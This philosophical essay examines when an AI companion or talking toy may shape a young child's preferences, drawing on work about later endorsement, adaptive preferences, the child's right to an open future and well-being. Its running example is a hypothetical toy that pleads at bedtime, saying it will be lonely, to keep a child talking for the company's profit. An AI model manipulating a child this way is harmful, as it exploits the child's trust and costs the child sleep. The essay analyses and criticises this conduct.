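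The philosopher Elizabeth Harman has shown why "I'll be glad I did it" can be a bad reason. In Pettigrew's version of one of her examples, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk disappears if she waits three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love her child and would not exchange that child for another. Her later gladness will be sincere, but it gives her no reason to conceive now. Similarly, an adult's gladness about how they were raised may be no reason to have raised them that way, because adults are often attached to the people they have become.

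Sunstein sees the danger, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. But he thinks the test still limits what people may do to one another. In his example, Gretchen used to eat heavy meals in her employer's cafeteria, but after a redesign she chooses salad and likes it. If she had disliked the salad, the redesign would have failed the test. The test limits toy makers only weakly, because they already have a commercial reason to avoid influences that children end up disliking. It also becomes weaker the more thoroughly an influence changes someone's preferences.

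Fabian and Dold (2022) argue in *Agentic preferences* that where people have no earlier preference, the policymaker's preference will often take its place. With a toy, it would be the company's preference. Fabian and Dold discuss a proposal to give cafeteria customers smaller plates, on the grounds that large ones mislead people about how much they want to eat. Customers were equally satisfied with the small plates. But plate size also conveys how much it is proper to eat, so the small plates might have introduced a bias where none existed.

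They would put more trust in preferences that people form by trying things and noticing how they feel. A would-be astronaut who keeps skipping the gym but loves her astrochemistry course may discover that she would rather do research on the ground. Young children learn what they like in a similar way, though much less deliberately. A toy that pleads with a child to stay interferes with this learning, because a child who feels sorry for the toy at every attempt to leave finds out little about whether he or she was tired of talking.

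### Weighing past, present and future selves

One repair is to require approval both before and after the influence. This would block the nudge towards adoption, but Pettigrew finds a case where it gives the wrong result. A person values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If they adopt, they will value these lives at only 12 and 8. They will approve of adopting both before and after, because they value parenthood slightly more each time, yet they would surely do better to stay child-free and live with a mild regret.

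Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a series of selves who share one life. Each self has utilities, which are numbers that measure how much it values each whole way that life and the world could go. The self who makes a decision acts on behalf of all of them, so it should use a weighted average of their utilities. A nudge is legitimate if the weighted average favours it both before and after the nudge.

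In the example of the happy parent, the person at first values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8. After adopting, they value parenthood at 128. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self gets one quarter, then parenthood scores:

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 128 = 38$$

A child-free life would keep its value of 12 throughout, so adoption has the higher value. It also has the higher value afterwards, as long as the parent gives more weight to the present self than to the past one. In the unhappy case, the same weights give parenthood 99 and a child-free life 120, so the nudge is not justified, which is the right result.

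Pettigrew therefore permits the first nudge, which had initially seemed wrong. The approval an influence produces can still justify it, but only if that approval is strong enough to outweigh the earlier self's reluctance. If the happy parent had come to value parenthood at only 20, it would have scored 11, and the nudge would not have been permissible.

The same method works on the bedtime example if the earlier scores stand for how much the child values growing up with or without the attachment. The child values attachment at −10 beforehand and 10 afterwards. With a weight of $w$ on the earlier self, attachment scores:

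$$-10w + 10(1-w) = 10-20w$$

Growing up without the attachment scores 5 no matter how the earlier and later selves are weighted, so pleading is legitimate if the earlier self gets less than a quarter of the weight.

### How much weight a four-year-old's values could carry

Pettigrew leaves much of the weighting of past, present and future selves to the person concerned. Every self normally deserves some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more, and so may a future self whom the decision will greatly affect. Beyond this, people may favour their present self or spread the weight evenly.

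An even spread leaves a young child almost unprotected. Suppose that each year of an eighty-year life counts equally, and that an influence changes somebody for good. At forty, the years before the influence carry half the weight, so on the bedtime figures the change scores 0 and fails. At four, they carry a twentieth, so the change scores 9 and passes. The rule would protect people over twenty and nobody younger, which gives anyone who wants to shape people a reason to start early. (Few children will still be attached to a toy at eighty, but a fear or a loyalty might last that long.)

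Giving most of the weight to the child's present self has the opposite fault. A weight of three quarters on the child who prefers blocks would rule out the coaxing teacher along with the toy, because the two had the same scores.

It is also doubtful that a four-year-old has the utilities this method needs, which are supposed to measure how much a self values the whole of a life. A four-year-old can care intensely about tonight, and this deserves some weight in deciding what happens tonight, but the child has no view about life as a whole. The child's past self, aged two or three, has even less to contribute. Giving either self more weight does not help if it has no such utilities.

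The child has not chosen any weights either. For adults who haven't, Pettigrew would allow a nudge only on strong evidence that they would choose weights that led them to approve of it both before and after. Without this condition, a government could set people's ends for them, which Pettigrew compares to party political propaganda in schools. The objection also applies to any actor with great power over a person's life, and a company whose toy talks to a child every evening has some of that power.

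Evidence of this kind can be statistical. Nearly all adults who can read are glad they can, however they learned, so it is reasonable to assume that a particular child will be glad too. This is better support than a forecast of the child's own approval, because the toy did not shape the adults' approval. It would justify encouraging children to read, brush their teeth and get enough sleep, but it would not settle whether a toy should encourage piety or competitiveness, since adults raised to have either trait often approve of having it.

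### Adaptive preferences

An adaptive preference is one a person has because of the options that were available. The idea bears on later endorsement because it gives a reason to doubt people who say they are content.

The usual starting point is *Sour Grapes* (1983), by the social theorist Jon Elster, which takes its title from a fable told by Aesop and La Fontaine. A fox finds that he cannot reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. He no longer wants them, but only because he could not have them. Elster argued that if people's wants shrink to fit what they can get, a society cannot show that it treats them fairly by pointing out that their wants are satisfied.

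In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), the economist Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. He argued that people in lasting deprivation learn to take pleasure in small mercies and keep their desires modest, so a measure of happiness or satisfied desire understates how badly off they are. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in the Indian state of Kerala. Women there earned less than men for heavy work and could not be promoted to the better jobs. Jayamma did not protest, and regarded this as the way things were. Nussbaum concluded that a just society should secure certain central capabilities for everyone, such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings, whether or not people have learned to want them.

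The philosopher Serene Khader gives a fuller definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). On her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that did not support flourishing, and the person could be expected to change it in better conditions. This does not imply that people with such preferences are dupes, because a woman who eats last so that her husband will not beat her may be making the best bargain open to her.

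Elster objects to how a preference arose, while Nussbaum objects to what is preferred. Khader uses the conditions in which a preference arose to help identify suspect cases, but holds that these preferences are bad because they harm flourishing. The two kinds of theory can lead to different judgments about a child's preferences. Only a theory like Elster's gives us reason to object when a toy tricks a boy into liking vegetables, and only one like Nussbaum's does when a girl discovers entirely on her own that she would rather talk to the toy than sleep.

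### Colburn's account of covert influence

Elster held that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but he could not define autonomy to his own satisfaction. He treated it as what remains after removing the desires that were formed in faulty ways. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, objects that this is circular, because we would need to know what autonomy is to tell which ways are faulty.

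Colburn instead defines autonomy positively, as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. One of the two conditions for deciding for oneself is endorsement, which means that if people reflected on what to pursue in life, they would judge some things to be valuable. This requires only a disposition to make such judgments. A gifted pianist who becomes a cancer researcher can meet the condition without ever having weighed the two careers, if she could have explained her choice when asked.

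The independence condition requires the person's reflection to be free of anything that would prevent the decision from being their own. Nobody is free of all influence, so the condition cannot require that. Colburn argues that it at least requires freedom from covert influence, which is influence that can explain the person's preference only if they are unaware of it.

His main illustration, borrowed from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People in the audience come to want ice cream and suppose this is because it is delicious, but an observer knows it is because of the hidden frames. Anyone in the audience who found this out would have to explain the desire differently. They might find some other reason to want ice cream, or might disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving. The cinema could even announce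 that it uses the technique, as long as the audience didn't know that the technique explained their desire.

The fox's change of mind is covert in the same sense. He believes the grapes are sour only because he cannot reach them, and he could not go on believing it for that reason if he were aware of it. Colburn concludes that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy because they violate the independence condition.

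This also lets Colburn explain why deliberate character planning is different. A violinist who injures her hand might train herself to love conducting. Her wants change to fit her options, as the fox's did, but she knows why and can say so. On Colburn's account, an unconscious process is a problem only if it has to be unconscious to explain the preference. Elster had sometimes distinguished character planning from adaptive preferences by whether the change was conscious, but people become hungry without deciding to, and nobody thinks this threatens their autonomy.

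An adult can even knowingly choose to have her character shaped by covert means. If she has failed to change her own tastes, she might ask an expert in hidden persuasion to do it for her. A four-year-old cannot make a decision like that, and a parent who buys a toy has not made it on the child's behalf unless the parent knows what the toy will do.

### Whether these theories fit a young child

In Elster's account, the fox wants the grapes before he gives them up, but a young child may have no earlier preference to adapt. A girl whose only companion after nursery has been a talking toy may prefer it to other children without ever having wanted their company and been disappointed. Her preference is still adaptive in the broad sense that it depends on the options she had, but it did not form in the way Elster describes.

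Khader's account does better here because it compares the girl's preference with what she needs and with what she would want in better circumstances. A carer could invite other children round and see whether her preference changes. The account works less well for a boy who has a brother, a garden and plenty of friends, but comes to prefer the toy because the company designed it to be hard to leave. His surroundings otherwise supported his flourishing. Theories of adaptive preference grew out of cases in which people had too few options, whereas the toy adds an option designed to be more attractive than the others. Counting the toy itself as a bad condition would require showing that it is bad for him, and the idea of adaptation would not help with that.

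Colburn's conditions are hard to apply for another reason. A four-year-old can say that sharing is good, which may be the beginning of endorsement, but can hardly reflect on which values to pursue. Young children are also unaware of most influences on them, so if "covert" simply meant unnoticed, parents would be covertly influencing their children all day.

On Colburn's account, an influence can be opaque to a child without being covert. A child whose father reads to her every evening may come to love books without knowing why. If she later learned that it began with those evenings, they would still explain her love of books, and she would probably be pleased. This distinction is the most useful part of Colburn's account for young children, because it permits the large part of ordinary upbringing that children don't understand while it is happening.

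The bedtime plea is different, though not entirely clear. The child says they are staying because the toy will be lonely. That could not be the reason if the child understood that the toy has no feelings and that longer conversations earn the company money, but the child might still stay out of habit or because the game is fun. It is also unclear how to imagine a four-year-old being "aware" of these facts, since the child may hear them without understanding them, and a child with an adult's understanding would be a different person. Colburn, who was not writing about children, did not need to settle this.

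### A substitute test

One test, which is this reference's own, is whether the influence would still work if carers saw it and the child later understood it. The test keeps Colburn's idea that a legitimate influence does not depend on being hidden, but applies it to the people who can understand the influence, namely the carers now and the child some years later.

In the carers' half of the test, we assume that a parent has seen the whole exchange and knows what the system's maker hopes to gain. An influence fails if it works only because the parent was absent. In the child's half, we assume that the child later learns, at perhaps twelve, how the influence worked. A preference passes if the child would then keep it for reasons they could give.

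A toy passes both halves of the test if it answers a question about dinosaurs so well that the child asks another. The teacher with the book passes both too. The bedtime plea probably fails both. Many parents who heard it would switch the toy off or explain that it is only a machine, and a twelve-year-old who learned why the toy had begged would have little reason left to stay.

Neither the child's later understanding nor the carers' knowledge is enough alone. The adoptive parent in Pettigrew's harsher example learns about the subliminal messages and the blackmail and still loves the child, so that influence would pass a test of later understanding. It would fail if a well-informed friend had been watching, because the friend could have pointed out what was happening. Carers' knowledge is not enough either, since a parent may be happy to let a toy frighten a child into obedience. The child's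 later understanding is some check on the parent, but a weak one if the fear has lasted.

The substitute test also differs from later endorsement because it depends on whether the influence needed to be concealed, rather than on whether the changed person approves. This makes it harder for an influence to pass by shaping how the person judges it, but that is still possible because the twelve-year-old's reasons may themselves come from the toy.

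Father Christmas is a hard case. A child who behaves well only because Father Christmas is watching will lose that reason on learning the truth. So although parents already know the truth, the good behaviour fails the child's half of the test, while a fondness for Christmas passes. This seems a fair result for a talking toy, which could tell a child every day of the year that someone is watching, though some readers will think it too strict on a harmless custom.

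Passing the test does not show that an influence is good. Sweets influence children even when nothing is hidden, and some adverts would pass too, because the advertising research showed that understanding an advert does little to protect children from it. The test only detects whether an influence depends on concealment, so judging whether the influence is good requires a separate account of what is good for children.

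It would also be hard to apply, because few parents will read transcripts of every conversation. A company could instead show typical exchanges to a varied group of parents before releasing a product, and tell them what it earns from longer use. Parents would disagree about some exchanges, and the company would at least learn from this which influences it should leave to each family.

### Sensible adaptation, and respect for what people want

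One objection to this line of thought is that adaptation is often sensible. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defends the Stoic and Epicurean idea that people do well to stop wanting what they cannot have, because this saves them disappointment and frees them from anyone who controls the things they want. Nussbaum herself accepts that people are better off for giving up their childhood wish to fly. Young children constantly have to adjust in this way, for example by accepting that they cannot stay up all night or keep a horse in a flat.

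Breakey replies to the critics by distinguishing changes that they tend to treat as the same. Someone who stops wanting the grapes has changed a preference, and may be wise to do so. The fox goes further and adopts a belief about the grapes without evidence. Others still want something but give up on getting it. Nussbaum also describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who thought the abuse was painful and bad but part of a woman's lot. Breakey points out that Vasanti never came to prefer the abuse. She had resigned herself to it, and something similar may be true of Jayamma and her wages.

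These distinctions also apply to children. If a boy's best friend moves away, a toy could support sensible adaptation by helping him enjoy other games, but not by telling him that the friend was never much fun or that his own wishes don't matter. Breakey also notes that sensible adaptation depends on knowing one's options. He cites the Stoic Epictetus, who observed that girls from the age of fourteen found that men valued them only for giving pleasure, and so began to adorn themselves and place their hopes in that. They adapted to the only option they could see. A four-year-old also knows of few options, and may rely on the toy to describe them.

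Dale Dorsey raises a different objection in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argues that adaptive preferences don't need special treatment as a category, and that when there is good reason to discount one, the reason is something other than its being adaptive. The discussion so far largely supports this. The toy's influence was wrong because it depended on concealment, or because the child lost sleep, and calling the resulting preference adaptive adds nothing to either complaint.

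But the concept is still useful as a warning about evidence. A company that finds children are happy with its toy has learned something about their experience, but not whether they would have been happier with a playmate. Sen made the same point about surveys of the poor. This point is compatible with Dorsey's view that an adaptive preference is, in itself, no worse than any other.

The remaining objection is that people can use the idea of adaptive preferences to excuse disrespect. Once outsiders decide that a woman's wants are products of her oppression, they may feel free to ignore what she tells them. To avoid this, Khader wants development workers to deliberate with people about their preferences instead of overruling them. The temptation to overrule is greater with children, because adults already have the power to do it and seldom need to give a reason.

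One reply draws on Breakey's example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game and would miss it deeply if she had to stop. Her parents acted wrongly, but it would now be wrong to stop her playing. Breakey also cites the philosopher Donald Bruckner's test, under which an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection. Amy's preference passes, and her endorsement matters for how other people should treat her now, but it doesn't excuse her parents.

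A child who has become attached to a pleading toy deserves similar respect, even though the child cannot yet pass Bruckner's test. The attachment is real, and throwing the toy away overnight may cause grief. Withdrawing it gradually, with something else to do at bedtime, would take the child's want seriously without treating it as a reason for the toy to keep pleading. The child's attachment also would not give the company any reason to produce the same attachment in other children. Breakey similarly holds that adults' adaptive preferences can properly decide what happens to them but not what opportunities others should have.

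## Keeping the child's future open

Later endorsement relies on the judgment of an adult whom the AI's influence helped to form. The third view of how to serve a young child tries to avoid this by leaving the important choices of the child's life open until the child can make them. This seems to spare designers from deciding what a good life is or predicting what a four-year-old will think at thirty.

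### Rights held in trust

The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future." Feinberg sorted rights by who holds them. Adults and children both have a right not to be assaulted. Only adults have rights such as the free exercise of religion, because using them takes an ability to choose that young children lack. Rights that belong mainly to children include rights to food and shelter, which children have because they depend on adults, and what Feinberg called rights-in-trust. A right-in-trust is an adult's right that others must save for the child until the child can use it.

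Someone can violate a right before its holder can use it. Feinberg's example is a two-month-old baby's right to walk down a public pavement. The baby cannot walk yet, but someone who cut off the baby's legs would violate that right immediately. The bioethicist Dena Davis makes the same argument about sterilising a young child, and Darby (2013), in *The child’s right to an open future*, asks whether that right rules out circumcising boys for non-medical reasons.

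Feinberg based the right on two values, self-determination and self-fulfilment. Adults are entitled to run their own lives and are usually the best judges of what will suit them, so making their choices for them in advance undermines both values. The right can also conflict with what the child wants now. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's remark that respecting the future adult often means stopping the child from choosing freely today. A system that satisfied every wish of a four-year-old could therefore violate the child's rights.

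### The Amish school case

Feinberg tested the idea on the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish fathers took their children out of school at 14 or 15, after the eighth grade, because they believed high school would endanger the children's salvation. A county court fined each father $5, but the Supreme Court decided that the state could not punish them.

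Chief Justice Burger wrote for the majority that if the state forced two more years of school on these children to "save" them from their parents, it would largely be deciding their religious future. Feinberg thought this overlooked the purpose of the extra schooling, which would be to let the children decide.

Justice Douglas, who dissented in part, wrote that the decision put the child's future at risk, not the parents'. A child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut would have to break with Amish tradition, so Douglas wanted the courts to ask the children what they wanted. Only one of the three children, 15-year-old Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she agreed with her parents. Asking is sensible for a 15-year-old but doesn't work for a four-year-old, who has no view on the matter.

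Douglas also cited a scholar of Amish life who had found that 30% of the members of one Pennsylvania church left, as well as reports that up to 50% left elsewhere. Amish children could evidently leave when they grew up, but they may have lacked the education to do much with that freedom. An open future must therefore require more than being allowed to leave.

Feinberg nevertheless accepted the result, for the reason Justice White gave in a separate opinion. Two years of school made little difference to the children and might matter a great deal to the survival of the Amish, though White would have viewed the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, finds this inconsistent, because Feinberg had said that education should give children as many opportunities as possible, and losing two years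 may well end a child's hopes of college. But in another passage Feinberg said only that a violation closes "certain key options", so whether he contradicted himself depends on which of these he meant.

### A self that others helped to make

Feinberg also worried about whose choice the right protects. To determine her own life, a grown woman must already have a self. She cannot have made that self entirely on her own, because she would have needed an earlier self to make it. Self-fulfilment raises the same problem, since what fulfils her depends partly on which interests her parents chose to encourage.

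He answered that character develops gradually. A child is never wholly unformed, because heredity and early surroundings give even a baby some inclinations, and people can begin making choices before their character is fully formed. If parents respect the child's inclinations at each stage, the child plays a growing part in shaping their own character.

This removes the paradox, but it does little to help someone design a toy for two-year-olds. The toy would be part of the child's early surroundings. If it made a child dependent on its company at two, the dependence would look like one of the child's own inclinations by four, and respecting that inclination would mean providing more of the toy's company. Following a child's inclinations isn't always good, either. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), the most thorough criticism of Feinberg's argument, the philosopher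 Joseph Millum points out that a lazy child still benefits from exercise and a shy one from practice with other people.

### Why the argument does not go through

Millum separates three readings of the child's right to an open future. On the weak reading, it protects only the development of the capacities a person needs to make autonomous choices at all. On the moderate reading, the future adult must also have some reasonable or especially important set of options. On the strong reading, the adult must have every option that adult rights protect, as far as feasible.

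Feinberg's method seems to lead to the strong reading. The method is to take each adult right, identify the actions it protects, and work out what a person would need to perform them. Anything on that list that someone could take away during childhood is then protected. The method gives no grounds to remove anything from the list, so anyone who prefers the moderate reading has to find grounds elsewhere.

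Millum then argues that the example of the baby's legs is misleading. Cutting off the legs violates the baby's present right to bodily integrity, and would be just as wrong if nobody expected the baby ever to walk. The baby also loses a capacity, which is a different kind of loss from having fewer places to walk to. Adults have a right to own property, but this does not entitle anyone to a particular house. Similarly, a child may have a claim to develop a capacity, but this does not show which opportunities for using it the child must have later. The example of the legs therefore supports at most the weak reading.

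Feinberg also hints at a more formal argument, which Millum reconstructs in five steps:

1. Adults' autonomy rights protect certain choices.
2. Nobody may make a protected choice for someone else without a very strong justification.
3. Children who grow into autonomous adults will have these rights.
4. So it will be wrong, once they are adults, for others to make those choices for them without such a justification.
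5. So it is wrong to make those choices for them now without one.

The last step does not follow from the fourth. Respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh says today that Bailu may borrow his pen, she may take it, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A young child is not yet autonomous, so there is no present decision to respect.

The pen example is weaker than it looks because Amitabh gives permission, which a four-year-old does not. Millum concedes that the point may not apply to people who have never been autonomous, but replies that Feinberg needed to prove that it doesn't. Feinberg's argument is therefore unproven, though its conclusion may still be true.

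In some cases the argument also works without its last step. If parents betroth a four-year-old girl and hold her to it at twenty, they override a choice that is hers by then, and the fourth step is enough to show that this is wrong. Moving to another town when she is four also changes the options she will have at twenty, but it doesn't commit her to any of them. Most of a talking toy's effects on a child's future are more like the move than the betrothal.

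The strong reading would be too demanding even if it had a better argument behind it. Freedom of political speech covers broadcasting on television and publishing a newspaper, and giving every child the means to do both at eighteen would bankrupt parents or the state. Requiring only that parents not close any options still has odd results. In one of Millum's examples, Graeme turns down a free baptism for his baby daughter from a sect that admits only people baptised as infants. In another, Shamina takes a job in a different city, where her son's new school is adequate but has no music lessons and teaches one language fewer. Each parent closes an option for good or makes it much harder to take up, but it is hard to believe that either violates their child's rights.

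A defender could insist that they do. People once thought it obvious that fathers had nearly absolute authority over their children, and were wrong. Millum replies that we would need an argument to overturn our judgement of Graeme and Shamina, and that the arguments have failed.

### Moderate versions, and options that exclude one another

The objection about cost has less force against software, because a company can offer a child ten thousand stories almost as cheaply as ten. But the child's time is still limited. In *The child's right to an open future?* (2003), Claudia Mills questions whether a child's future can or should be kept open. One reason for doubt is that a child can pursue some options only by giving up others. A child with one spare hour a day has 365 hours a year. Spread over a hundred activities, that is less than four hours each, which is too little to learn to play the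 violin. Similarly, children whose family visits a different place of worship every week learn about many religions but don't experience growing up in one.

Ebels-Duggan, in *How Not to Solve the Liberal Dilemma of Childrearing*, adds that good parents close some options on purpose. She calls an option "live" if a person can take it seriously as a possibility for their own life. Parents who teach a child that other people matter hope the child will grow up unable to take complete selfishness seriously. Deciding which options are worth keeping live therefore requires relying on values. Amish parents make this decision too, and by their own values they deprive their children of nothing worth having. Their critics must then argue that those values are mistaken, which is harder than claiming only to protect the child's freedom.

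This makes the view much less appealing to designers. A company that wanted to keep every worthwhile option open for its users would first have to decide which options were worthwhile, and families disagree about that.

Most defenders hold a moderate version. In *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006), Mianna Lotz replies to Mills and argues that parents must help to provide a range of feasible and valuable options and develop the child's ability to seek information, reflect critically and think independently. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and colleagues ask for much the same, including a "reasonable range" of opportunities.

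One can defend such a position by asking what autonomy rights are for. A right to own property is of little use to someone who will never have any, so if we help children become able to use their rights, we should also leave them something to use those rights on. Millum thinks this reasoning leads to sensible conclusions, but points out that it reverses Feinberg's argument, because we now need to know which options children are entitled to before we can say what the right protects. Lotz's account of the duties draws on other philosophers' work about helping people become autonomous and makes little use of Feinberg's method.

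In a later article, *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) goes further and denies that there is any distinctive right of this kind. He argues that when claims about such a right are justified, the child's interests or other familiar rights already justify them. Even if he is correct, Lotz's duties may stand, since a toy that made a child less able to think independently would still harm the child's interests. Bandman similarly gives up the right to an open future, but replaces it with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as liberty.

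### What a child-facing system could close off

Millum lists four things adults can affect during childhood that a right to an open future might cover: capacities, skills, options and preferences. The list is useful even to someone who rejects the right. Millum notes that duties not to interfere usually bind everyone, while duties to provide fall mostly on parents and the state. A toy company would then have no duty to give children music lessons, but it would have a duty not to harm them.

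A system could impair a child's capacity by exercising it for them. Suppose a toy proposes a new game whenever a child hesitates. The child is never bored for long, but never has to work out what to do next. Millum observes that nobody could learn to speak without some chance to practise, so a right to develop a capacity includes a right to the opportunities it needs. Presumably, learning to make up one's mind takes practice too. Even on the weak reading, then, a designer should leave some of the deciding to the child.

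Skills are more specific, like reading, running or picking up social cues. When a girl holds a wooden block to her ear and says hello, a talking toy could answer as the caller, announce that a dragon has escaped from the zoo, and tell her how the zookeepers caught it. She may enjoy this, but she has done little of the pretending. If the toy had asked who was calling, she would have had to invent the caller herself. How much this matters depends on what else she does with her day and how easily she could catch up later. Millum notes that some skills are very hard to acquire after childhood, so a toy that replaced the only conversations a child had in a grandparent's language might do more lasting harm than one that told too many stories.

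A person's options depend on their circumstances as well as their abilities. If a boy loves videos of diggers, a recommender may soon show him nothing else. This narrows his options for a while, but a trip to the library restores them, so it doesn't settle any important choice. It is more serious if a company records his bedtime confidences and lets them leak. At twenty he would normally decide who knows such things about him, but the leak has already taken that decision from him, much as parents do when they arrange a child's betrothal. Child-facing systems rarely take away an adult choice in this way.

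The same recommender could also change the boy's preferences. After a year of watching diggers, he might turn away from a film about horses he would once have enjoyed, though he would still be free to learn to ride. Millum argues that a right derived from adults' rights does not rule this out. Adults have no right that others leave their preferences alone, so shaping a child's preferences cannot violate such a right in advance.

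Some ways of changing preferences are still wrong. Millum thinks it would generally be wrong to cure a man of a taste for whisky by hypnotising him without his consent, but fine to show him evidence that heavy drinking raises the risk of cancer. Brainwashing a child is wrong because it damages the capacity for autonomous action. But Millum also holds that manipulation is wrong because it disrespects a person's autonomy, and concludes in a footnote that worries about manipulation do not apply to young children, because they cannot yet make decisions based on reasons.

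A toy that pleads with a four-year-old to stay may be manipulating the child in an objectionable sense. A four-year-old who says "I'm tired, I want to stop" has a reason and is trying to act on it. Millum accepts that an older child's emerging autonomy deserves some respect, and it is hard to see why a younger child's lesser autonomy should deserve none. The plea is also open to other objections, since it deprives the child of sleep and may teach the child something false.

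A child is owed more than an open future. *the right to open present* (2014) asks whether parents could make every choice for a girl until she was 18 if she then had plenty of options. The post answers that this would be bad even if she were not going to live long. The same objection would apply to a toy that controlled every minute of a child's play, even if it did not reduce her future options.

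### What survives for design

The duty to protect children's capacities is well supported. Millum thinks few philosophers would dispute it, and it does not depend on Feinberg's derivation. For a system that talks with young children, the duty means leaving them room to decide, invent and stop. Designers should also take the most care over effects that are hard to undo, so leaked recordings and the loss of a language deserve much more care than a month of digger videos.

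A duty to maximise options has no comparable support. Feinberg wrote that a neutral state would ideally expose each child to as many influences as possible, chosen as randomly as possible, and favour none of them. A recommender could come close to this by choosing videos at random, but few parents would want that. Murdoch defends a version of the open future, but sees no reason to give racist views as much time as tolerant ones. Under a more modest rule, such as the requirement in Constructive Alignment to preserve a person's future options under uncertainty, someone still has to decide which options count.

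The view gives little guidance on which preferences a system may encourage. A toy that praised competition and a toy that praised sharing could both leave a child able to reconsider those values at twenty. Feinberg expected parents to pass on their own values by example and teaching, and he thought their intimacy with their children and affection for them put them in a privileged position to do so, a position that a toy company cannot claim.

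## Promoting the child's good under parents' authority

Parents who pass on their values must believe that some things are more worth wanting than others. The fourth view of how to serve a young child is explicitly based on the same judgement. On this view, serving a child means promoting what is good for the child, which includes helping the child to want good things, and parents have most of the authority to decide what this involves. A teacher who has turned a reluctant boy into a reader has therefore done nothing wrong, provided that reading is good for him.

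### Desires that are easy to satisfy

According to the desire theory of well-being, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. In *Human Flourishing versus Desire Satisfaction* (1999), the philosopher Richard Arneson considers what this theory implies for a parent who wants the best for a child. The parent can help satisfy the child's existing desires and can also influence which new ones the child acquires. If satisfaction is all that counts, the parent should instil desires that are easy to satisfy.

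On the simplest version of the theory, the expected value of a desire is its strength multiplied by the chance of satisfying it. Suppose a girl could grow up wanting either to be a concert cellist, with a strength of 10 and a one-in-five chance of success, or to collect bottle tops, with a strength of 5 and near certainty of success. The first desire has an expected value of 2 and the second almost 5, so a parent who followed the theory would steer her toward wanting to collect bottle tops.

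It is sometimes sensible to steer children toward desires that are easier to satisfy, as when parents teach them not to set their hearts on a pony. Arneson's argument depends only on the claim that ease of satisfaction cannot be all that makes a desire worth instilling.

Parents cannot control a child's desires very precisely, and most parents also care about other things. A child-facing system may be better able to follow the theory, because it can supply what it has taught the child to want. If a child wants to talk with a toy, the toy can satisfy that desire at any hour and for almost no money, whereas satisfying a desire for a best friend depends on another child.

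A system that aimed to satisfy a person's desires over their whole life would therefore have the same incentive as the pleading toy in the bedtime example, and the desire theory gives no reason to call the result a mistake.

A desire theorist might answer that only informed desires count, but a woman could know all about cellos and still prefer her bottle tops. Counting only the desires a person already has would give the parents of a newborn almost no guidance.

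### Three kinds of theory

Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Arneson defends a theory of this kind. On this view, cello lessons can be good for a girl who will never play on a stage, and a child who wants only a toy's company and gets it is still worse off for having no friends. But these theories may count things as good for children even when they mean nothing to them. A boy who plays the violin beautifully and hates every minute has achieved something, but it is hard to say how much good it does him.

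Hybrid theories say that something makes a person's life better only if it is worth having and the person also wants or enjoys it. On this view, the violin does the boy no good in itself until he comes to like it, and the bottle tops do the girl little good however much she likes them. Arneson's problem returns in a much milder form, because these theories still imply that a parent should steer each child towards whichever worthwhile things the child will most easily come to enjoy. Many parents already do this when they give a restless child a drum instead of a violin.

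Philosophers disagree about whether one theory of well-being fits people of all ages. Gheaus (2021), in *Childhood*, assumes that one does, though the particular goods may vary from person to person, and cites Anthony Skelton's work for the possibility that children need a separate theory. A hybrid theory seems to suit four-year-olds particularly well, because it counts their enjoyment as part of their good without relying on their judgement of what is worth enjoying. Someone else has to make that judgement, and a toy's designer would need to know who that is.

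### What good parents do

In *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006), the philosopher Connie Rosati proposes to learn how preferences should be formed by looking at what good parents do. Good parents raise children who can form preferences well. A father may hope that his daughter will love music, but it would be a greater failure if she grew up unable to tell what she loved, or to give it up when it no longer suited her.

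The proposal could easily become circular if the only way to recognise good parents were by the good preferences their children form. It avoids this to the extent that we can recognise good parenting by how parents behave, and the philosopher Amy Mullin's work offers some help with that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Childhood* describes her view that even quite young children can act autonomously in some parts of their lives. To do so, they need to care steadily about something, control their impulses, connect what they do with what they want, and have some confidence that it will work. Adults support this when they give children relevant information and reasons for requests, take an interest in how they feel, and offer them structured choices.

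A machine could do much of this. A toy can ask whether a girl wants to build a bridge or a castle, explain why a tall tower falls over, and ask what she liked about the last game. It can let her lose sometimes and stop playing when she wants to stop. It could also be more patient than a tired parent.

Other things that good parents do depend on a lasting relationship in which the adult must answer for what happens. A mother who says no to a third biscuit has to live with the child's anger, and will still be there when the child forgives her. She notices that her son has started avoiding a game he used to love, because she remembers how he was before his friend moved away. If she was wrong to make him go to swimming lessons, he can reproach her for it at fifteen, and she can apologise. A toy could store a record of the lessons, but its manufacturer might stop supporting it long before the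 boy was old enough to complain.

Someone can shape a child well without staying in the child's life permanently. A nursery teacher may know a child for only a year, but parents can question her, the nursery can dismiss her, and she sees the children again the next morning. A toy is a better substitute for her picture books than for her, because she can choose a book, notice that it frightens a child, and put it away.

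Rosati's proposal is also incomplete, because good parents care about more than their children's ability to form preferences. They want their children to be kind, and would not be satisfied if a son reflected carefully and chose to be cruel.

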